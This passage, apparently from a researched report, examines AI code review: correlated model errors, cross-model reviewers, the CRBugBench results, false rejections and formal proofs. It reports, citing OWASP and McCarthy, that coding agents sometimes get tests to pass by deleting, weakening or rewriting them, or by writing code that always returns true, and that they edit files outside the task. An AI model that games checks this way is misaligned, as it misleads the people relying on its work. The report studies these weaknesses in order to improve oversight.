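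The result has several other weaknesses. Song worked alone and reused Claude reviews from earlier papers. The records of those reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them against what the model wrote. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which an outside model failed to return a usable review, and one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. That run belonged to a different condition, so excluding it does not affect the main comparison.

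A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing the finding's wording with a Korean description of the error. Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the first run, so the program may have undercounted the errors it found. The headline comparison also used a good run. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs therefore found more errors whichever runs were used, but the size of the gap varied.

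Song also repeated the comparison on published results from a different test, in which two models had checked their own answers for errors and Claude 3 Opus, as the outside reviewer, had checked the same answers. The mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero. These results came from early-2024 models and a different kind of task, so they neither confirm nor refute the main finding.

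### Models that make the same mistakes

Studies of multiple-choice questions provide much larger samples, and researchers can see which wrong answer each model gave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of results. In one, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

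When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. The same was true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company's name is also an imperfect guide to which models share mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

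A model is a poor judge of another model that makes the same mistakes, because it marks their shared wrong answers as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the study adjusted for those models' accuracy.

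Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, people will find it harder to catch a model's mistakes, and a second model will be less likely to catch them.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models label 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

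n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item.

### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

Users normally have no answer key, so they cannot tell whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the answers. They gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair had to be true. A model that accepts both claims is therefore wrong about the false one, and two models that each accept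 both share that error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. Those answers are inconsistent, so anyone can count them without doing the arithmetic and conclude that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Those answers are consistent, so nobody can distinguish them from correct ones without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues call the minimum found this way the consistency floor, and they prove that nobody can establish a higher one from such answers without further assumptions.

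After a correction for models that answer yes too often, the floor detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors on the three hardest sets of claims. It works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all of their shared errors are consistent. The floor may therefore detect fewer shared errors as models improve.

A programmer could try the same idea on the refund feature by asking two models, in separate conversations, whether payments/card treats the number it receives as dollars, and then whether it treats it as cents. If both models answer yes to both questions, someone should read the file. If both say yes to dollars and no to cents, the check misses the error and the customer still gets 40 cents. Gorbett and colleagues did not test their method on code, where it is harder to write pairs of claims so that exactly one must be true.

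The study also tested the common advice to choose a reviewer from another model family. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true, and compared these readings rather than the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

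The joint-miss formula explains why the benefit was so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept by 0.16 × 0.10, or 1.6 percentage points. Some pairs shared errors on 0.5% of the false claims and others on 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring each pair's accuracy and shared errors on realistic cases instead of relying on model family.

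Among the claims that both models accepted, 23% of the tenth that a probe was least certain about were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. The probe could help people decide which agreements to check, but it requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not normally give users of their closed models.

None of these correlations should be put into the joint-miss formula to predict how many code defects two reviewers will both miss. They come from models answering fixed questions, where every model considers the same claim. A code reviewer can also miss a defect because it never opened the file or stopped after finding three others, and those misses may be more or less correlated than wrong answers. The 0.31 from Song's counts is based on a task closer to code review, but it describes one pair of reviews of planted errors, two thirds of which were not in code.

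### What a new conversation changes

Reviewing in a new session seems to make a model less lenient without helping it find many more errors. In Song's data, Claude's F1 was 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% when it reviewed it in the session where it had written it, a difference that could be chance. The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. On average, 60% of the errors that either found were found by both, compared with 52% for two reviews in separate new sessions. These figures are only a rough guide, because overlap can also be lower when one review finds fewer errors.

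This is compatible with the large effect Khullar and colleagues found. They asked models to rate a given patch, where leniency directly affects the rating. Song asked models to find errors in a whole document, where a reviewer must notice a problem before it can be lenient about it.

Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation, which had an F1 of 21.7%, was the only approach that did significantly worse than a review in a new session. A programmer who wants a second opinion from the same model would therefore do better to open a new session than to reply "are you sure?"

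If the new conversation includes the agent's reasoning, the reviewer may still adopt the agent's view of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to do this when it read other agents' records for METR.

### When another model is worth using

Outside code review, there is good evidence that a model from another family checks better. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured the benefit as

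gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are correct (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16)), a gain of 17 percentage points. If the reviewer also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, the gain is zero.

On average, the gain was largest when the reviewer came from another family and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model mostly repeats the first. Two newer families visibly checked their work in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for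 two older families.

In programming, the outcome depends heavily on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and submitted the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
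|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's solutions improved a lot when it reviewed them itself, and somewhat more when Claude reviewed them. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke 13 correct ones and fixed only three. Only ten of Claude's solutions were wrong, so any reviewer could fix few and break many. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's solutions also worked no better than having Claude write them in the first place, which cost about half as much.

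The damage came from letting the reviewer replace the solution. A reviewer that only comments cannot break correct code by itself, though someone then has to decide which comments to follow. The tasks were short, self-contained puzzles, and newer versions of both models have since been released, so the table is better evidence that it matters which model writes and which reviews than that Claude is the better reviewer today.

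### Giving the reviewer different information

Even very different models can make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading text. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a defect in the testing tool Selenium that every model in its comparison approved. A code comment and the pull request's description stated what the code was supposed to do, and the models accepted this as evidence that it did. If the refund agent writes in its description that the code converts dollars to cents, reviewer models from five companies could all accept that claim. Removing the description and comments before one of the reviews would at least give that reviewer a reason to check the code itself.

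A reviewer also needs something to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what the program should do, a reviewing model can only check the code against itself, and two models of the same family will miss nearly as much together as one does alone. The claim about two models goes further than the evidence, since Claude's second review in Song's experiment found additional errors. But the refund feature does need a separate statement, because the code doesn't show whether the shop wants to keep the delivery charge.

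When Song showed reviewers only the finished work, without the user's original request, the two weaker outside models scored slightly higher and GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Song suggests that reviewers who see the request may check the work against its items and overlook other faults. The differences were not tested for statistical significance, and the weakest model's gain shrank to 0.9 points when failed sessions were counted as reviews that found nothing.

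The most useful information comes from outside the models. Cuadron and Gupta had agents do 20 jobs in a row on the same program, each building on the code from the job before. When an agent made a mistake without noticing, it repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests during the next job. When it received the message "verification failed" and one chance to repair its work, it repaired 28% to 60%. Starting a new conversation on the same code without the message did not help. With a message after every failed job, the share of programs that were correct at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average, although the repairs also made agents somewhat more likely to break features that had worked.

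Hidden tests triggered the message in this experiment, but a person who tries the feature can often see that something is wrong without understanding the code. More detail helps further, and for two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. If an employee makes a $40 test refund and tells the agent that 40 cents arrived, the agent has a fact that no reviewer of the description would have had.

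## AI code reviewers tested against known bugs and human reviews

A company that trusts a second model and good tests may decide that people no longer need to read code. StrongDM, which makes security software, set up a team on this basis in July 2025, with rules that people must not write or review code. According to StrongDM, team members specify what the software should do and correct problems in the system as a whole. Programmers call this a "dark" or "lights-off" factory, after plants where robots work without lighting.

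### The argument over removing human reviewers

McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that, until late 2024, agents that worked on a program for a long time piled up errors until it collapsed. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude, long runs began to make programs more correct. Ordinary tests were still not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returns "true", or could rewrite the test. The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code. A model judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults still reach customers.

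OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* gives the opposite advice. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, wants a developer to review and approve every AI-written change before merging it. Agents often edit files unrelated to the task, and they sometimes get tests to pass by deleting them, weakening them or making them expect the faulty behaviour. OWASP also wants a named person to answer for each change, so it does not accept an AI's approval as a substitute. But human reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss the other edits, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in work with agents.

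Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, voted in August 2026 on whether to accept AI-written contributions. The nine options ranged from a ban to permission with conditions, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and are responsible for it. This is weaker than OWASP's rule because the contributor's own review is enough and disclosing AI use is voluntary. A weakness of the resolution, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, is that it relies entirely on human review, which is among the first things teams drop when the volume of code rises.

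McCarthy and OWASP agree that an agent's tests of its own code prove little, but they disagree about the remedy and partly about what review is for. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach overturns the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. Someone who agrees could want a human reviewer even if that reviewer never found a bug. Experiments cannot settle whether responsibility requires a human reviewer, but they can show how many bugs get through when only an AI reads the code.

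### A thousand pull requests with known bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI code reviewers on a benchmark called CRBugBench. It contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the code was merged. In the other half, reviewers had missed the bug and somebody reported it afterwards. The researchers traced each of these missed bugs to the pull request that had last touched the lines changed by the fix. They checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and possible to detect.

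Each AI reviewer received the whole project, the proposed change and its description, with no hint that anything was wrong. It listed its findings, most serious first. A panel of three models then decided whether any of the first five findings matched the known bug. The table shows six of the ten models tested.

| Reviewer | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people missed | Average cost per review |
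|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which was the best model five months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so today's best reviewers may well do better.

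For every 100 bugs in the benchmark, people caught 50 and Opus 5 caught about 72. Together they caught 82, including ten that Opus 5 missed. On these figures, dropping the human reviewers would let through ten more bugs per hundred than using both, and dropping Opus 5 would let through 32 more. However, the figure of 50 for people is an artefact of how the researchers built the benchmark, because they chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. This split roughly matched the proportions they had seen while collecting the bugs, but neither group includes bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

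The benchmark does not measure the rate of false reports. For the bugs that people had missed, Opus 5 wrote an average of 6.8 findings per review, or about 680 per 100 reviews. At most 69 of those 100 reviews identified the known bug within the first ten findings. The other 600 or so findings may be real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes, and someone has to read them to find out. Every pull request in the benchmark contains a bug, so the results also do not show how these reviewers handle correct code.

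### When AI reviewers miss bugs

The researchers estimated how much each condition changed the odds of finding a bug when the other conditions stayed the same. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.

| Condition | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The changed lines alone reveal the bug | 2.62 | 72% |
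| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The pull request mixes in another type of change, such as tests or settings | 0.80 | 44% |
| The pull request is much larger (one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug makes the program harder to use instead of giving wrong results | 0.45 | 31% |

Project size made no significant difference after accounting for the size of the change. The 40-cent refund is therefore a fairly good case for an AI reviewer, because the diff includes both the lines that use dollars and the lines that use cents. The monthly sales report is a bad case because nothing in the diff points to it.

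AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The monitors that Sun and colleagues tested had the same weakness. In one case, Opus 5 used the faulty line as the standard of correct code for checking the rest of the file.

Reviewers ran code in only 8% of their steps, but running it sometimes helped. When Opus 5 reviewed new code for a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the code on them and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. A reviewer that only read the code could easily have missed this.

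Asking for a longer, more thorough list of findings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by about five points at roughly the same cost, but barely helped Opus 5. Using several agents, for example to improve a first review or merge independent ones, raised recall by an average of 2.8 points at 3.7 times the cost. Three reviews by different models did no better than three by GPT-5.6 Sol, further evidence that mixing models alone adds little.

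On another 800 pull requests from two very large private projects at one company, recall was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private projects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source ones, but this difference explained just a fifth of the gap in recall. Some of the rest is probably because the AI reviewers lacked knowledge that only the company's staff have. Models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which would inflate the main results.

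The researchers conclude that lights-off work is justified only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. For anything more important, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. That is sensible advice for teams that would otherwise rely on AI review alone, but it applies less to StrongDM, whose main safeguard is running the program through scenarios, which CRBugBench did not test. The advice also depends on the person reading the code, since a reviewer who no longer reads closely will not find the extra ten bugs. At the company that doubled its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment.

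People and AI reviewers also tend to notice different problems. In CRBugBench, people were much better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. A project that keeps human reviewers mainly to find crashes is therefore using them where they have the least advantage.

### Human comments on instruction files

AI reviewers do far worse when the text under review has no right answer. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied instruction files, which tell agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A careless sentence in one of these files can affect everything an agent later does, but in 71.9% of the 2,870 pull requests they examined, no reviewer made a substantive comment on the file.

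They then collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 of these pull requests, and gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the full project. A concern counted as found only if the AI's review made the same point. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 3.9% of the concerns. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 3.2%, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, found 1.3%. Together, the three found 6.9%. The table groups the concerns, a few of which appear in two rows.

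| What the human reviewer questioned | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether facts, commands and rules are correct | 551 | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Whether anything is missing, vague or repeated | 835 | 35 | 28 | 5 |
| Whether agents will load the file and act on it safely | 137 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Whether the content is warranted | 370 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Spelling and layout | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

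Yang, He and Zhou argue that AI reviewers almost never notice whether content is warranted. The fourth row, which combines several kinds of concern, supports this only in part. The reviewers found none of the 32 concerns about content aimed at the wrong reader, such as a human maintainer instead of the agent, and only 1 of the 146 about lines too trivial to include. But OpenCode and Claude Code each found 5 of the 98 concerns about whether a rule should exist at all, which is better than their own averages. Claude Code and Codex found none of the concerns about spelling and layout, even though AI reviewers comment on these more often than people do. A low score here can therefore mean that a reviewer commented on something else, and two people reviewing the same file might also raise few of the same concerns.

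Many of the missed concerns were substantive. Where the outcome was known, the pull requests' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one found. In one case, OpenCode praised a file for avoiding an old folder, although the human reviewer had pointed out that the folder did not exist.

The products' design may explain some of the failure. Each ran its standard review command, which was probably designed mainly for code, and about a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that didn't address the file's contents. AI tools do much better at a similar task on code. Yang, He and Zhou cite another benchmark built from human review comments, in which individual tools scored between 20% and 32%. The scoring differs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

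Instruction files are harder to review partly because no test can determine whether a written rule is necessary, whereas a program can crash or return a wrong number. Two thirds of the pull requests only added instructions, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare them with. A reviewing agent may also load the file as instructions to itself and follow the rules it is supposed to question. If the online shop's file said "always keep the delivery charge on partial refunds", a model could check whether the code does so, but not whether the shop wants the rule. Code contains such choices too, so AI reviewers probably have some of the same weakness on ordinary pull requests, where a benchmark of confirmed bugs would not detect it.

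### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer can also err by objecting to code that works. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to judge whether the program met the written requirement, and they could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

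The models tended to reject more correct programs when they were asked to do more. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 73.2% when it also had to explain its verdict and fix the code, though with the longer request it accepted almost no faulty programs. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed there was a logic error, often without giving an input that would produce a wrong result. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had made up.

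The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation probably did not lead the models to reject the code. They more likely rejected it because the request for a fix implied that something was wrong.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six current models and found serious faults in the answer key. For the largest set of tasks, the checking program defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 of the faulty ones. The answer key's 533 pairs came from only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times.

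Farrag first removed programs that failed stronger tests or would not run, and added Java versions of some tasks. Some of the remaining programs labeled correct were still faulty. One was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that correctly rejected this program was marked wrong because the answer key listed the program as correct. Farrag found 79 such cases by checking disputed programs against the written requirements.

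| Reviewers and labels | "Correct" programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The labels did not cause the fall between the first two rows. Farrag used newer models but also changed other settings, so the study cannot isolate the effect of better models. The last three rows come from the same experiment, and most of the apparent overcorrection in them disappears as the labels improve. The figure in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false rejections, but by 2.2 percentage points, compared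 with 18.8 in the original study.

When Farrag's models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanation identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, according to model judges, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. Their fixes to programs that were already correct were riskier, and 35 of 121 broke the program or did not run. A team should therefore test a reviewer's fixes before applying them.

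An AI reviewer that could run code still raised false alarms. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of the Python programs under the second set of labels. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 runs where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, which showed whether the new version worked but not whether the original was faulty.

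These were short functions with clear requirements. Cuadron and Gupta found much higher rates of both kinds of error on finished agent jobs, so ordinary code review is unlikely to match either the 5.9% or the near-perfect detection of faulty programs.

### What false alarms cost

When most code is correct, false rejections take up a lot of time even if their rate is low. The next table applies Farrag's final rates for the explain-and-fix prompt to 100 programs. Farrag calculated the first two rows, and the third extends the calculation to a team whose code is rarely faulty.

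| Faulty programs, out of 100 | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them are faulty, and a developer needs 20 minutes to confirm that an objection is wrong. The AI reviewer would find all ten or so faulty changes but also raise about 58 false alarms, which would take 19 hours to clear. The 16.0% false alarm rate from the less accurate labels would raise the estimate to about 53 hours. A team that tests AI reviewers on its own past code could therefore reject a good one because some of the code it believed to be correct was faulty.

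Farrag suggests, but did not test, that a team could reduce wrong rejections by asking for a verdict first and requesting an explanation only after a rejection. A second review by the same model may also help, since it accepted 28 of the 167 programs that the model had wrongly rejected. However, a second review could also accept some faulty code that the first had rejected.

### How AI comments change what people find

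When people review code alongside an AI, its comments may change where they look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in a controlled study with expert developers, presented at a software engineering conference in 2025. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the AI-written reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find additional minor problems. The developers did not find additional serious problems, save time or become more confident.

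Better models could change that result, since a review that points out a serious bug is more useful than one that lists small faults. Newer evidence is mixed. In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, most developers thought AI made their reviews better and faster. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had not read the code closely enough themselves after relying on an AI review. Those answers fit the 2025 experiment, but they are opinions, and the survey did not count the bugs people found with and without AI comments.

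The effect could weaken the claim that people and Opus 5 together catch 82 of every 100 known bugs. The human reviewers in that calculation found their bugs without seeing Opus 5's comments, and ten of the 82 are bugs that only they found. If the comments drew them away from half of those ten, the total would fall to 77. Reviewers could guard against this by reading the riskiest files before opening the AI's comments, though this would use some of the time AI review is supposed to save.

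## Tests and proofs in place of reading

With a test or a proof, a person can read a short statement of what must be true instead of the code, and have a computer check the code against it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Kleppmann thinks proofs suit language models because a proof checker, a small program, rejects every invalid proof, so it does no harm if a model writes nonsense before it finds a proof that works.

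### One function, tested and proved

Suppose the shop's agent writes a function that sorts a list of refunds from smallest to largest. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues use a sorting function to compare two kinds of test in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. An example-based test gives the function one list, such as 1, 3, 2, and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. A property-based test states a rule, in this case that no number in the result is larger than the next. A tool then generates many lists and looks for one whose result breaks the rule. Both kinds of test check the function only on the lists that the computer tried.

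A proof covers every list. Suppose the function takes the refunds one at a time and puts each into the result just before the first larger amount, or at the end if there is none. The result starts empty, and an empty list is in order. If the result is in order before a refund is added, it is still in order afterwards, because everything before the new amount is no larger and everything after it is larger. So the result is in order however many refunds there are. For real code, a proof checker confirms that each step of such an argument follows from fixed rules of logic.

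However, the rule about order is incomplete, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The table shows which checks would catch three faulty versions of the function.

| Fault | Example test with 1, 3, 2 | Proof that the result is in order | Proof that the result is in order and has the same refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Caught | Missed | Caught |
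| Drops repeated amounts | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Leaves lists of more than 1,000 refunds unsorted | Missed | Caught | Caught |

A single example catches the empty list, which gets past a proof about every possible input.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, published the largest project of this kind on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its code.

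A fuzzer can establish only that a test program has not crashed so far. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every input up to a size limit, and Claude proved these statements for 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof establishes that the test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the code checks as it runs). No fuzzer could try all of those inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

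Attempts at the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project. One bug let certain inputs to the library libexpat write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. At the earlier example's rate of 300 lines an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 300 years to read them. That reading is unnecessary because the core of a proof system called Rocq checked that the proofs establish the statements. This check rejects an argument with a faulty step, however persuasive, whereas people often accepted wrong answers when a model's explanation sounded sensible. The proofs are also about the compiled program, the instructions that a chip runs, so they do not depend on the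 compiler having translated the source code correctly.

The guarantee excludes inputs of 64 MB or more and library functions that the test programs never call. The test programs are also single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. Many real applications run several threads that share memory, so a library that passes every single-threaded proof can still crash when one thread discards data that another is still using. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, where an application loads a library as it runs.

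Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof applies to the patched version, so people who run the old one are no safer. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory, a model of the Linux operating system and a type of chip called RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a program on x86 chips, which are harder to model but much more widely used.

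The proofs' most important omission is wrong results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that software that breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work rarely fails in a way that automated tools can detect. Refund code that pays 40 cents instead of $40 exits normally. The proofs would cover this fault only if somebody wrote an assertion in the test program that $40 becomes 4,000 cents.

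### The comparison with seL4

Before AI, the best-known proof of this kind was for seL4, the core of an operating system. That proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 220 working days a year, each person verified about two lines of code a day. Anthropic and Theorem needed a few weeks. Even if all 15 listed authors had worked full time for six weeks, the total would be less than two person-years.

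The cost did fall, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what a detailed specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that test programs do not crash. Claude also produced a few stronger proofs. According to OpenNET, one shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, follows the published standard for its compression format. That proof was possible because a written standard already existed.

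### A theorem from 10,000 agents

Proofs can also replace reading agents' traces. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and that formal verification took another 17. If every agent ran throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent running continuously.

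Nobody has to read any of that to know the theorem is true, because OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a proof system similar to Rocq. Any wrong guesses or false reports the agents made cannot make the finished proof invalid.

The traces could still matter for questions that a valid proof cannot settle, such as who had the idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

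People also have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and Lean would not detect that a reader had mistaken it for a theorem about a fluid with no outside force. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof for that case.

This confirmation is harder for some statements than for others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The Navier–Stokes statement depends on formal definitions of terms such as "smooth", so checking it takes a specialist.

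### What people still have to trust

Statements about software are usually longer, because they depend on a description of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the machine's instructions. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 87 hours to read the 26,000 lines and about 21,700 hours to read the proofs. Formal definitions are dense, so reading them would probably take longer than this estimate.

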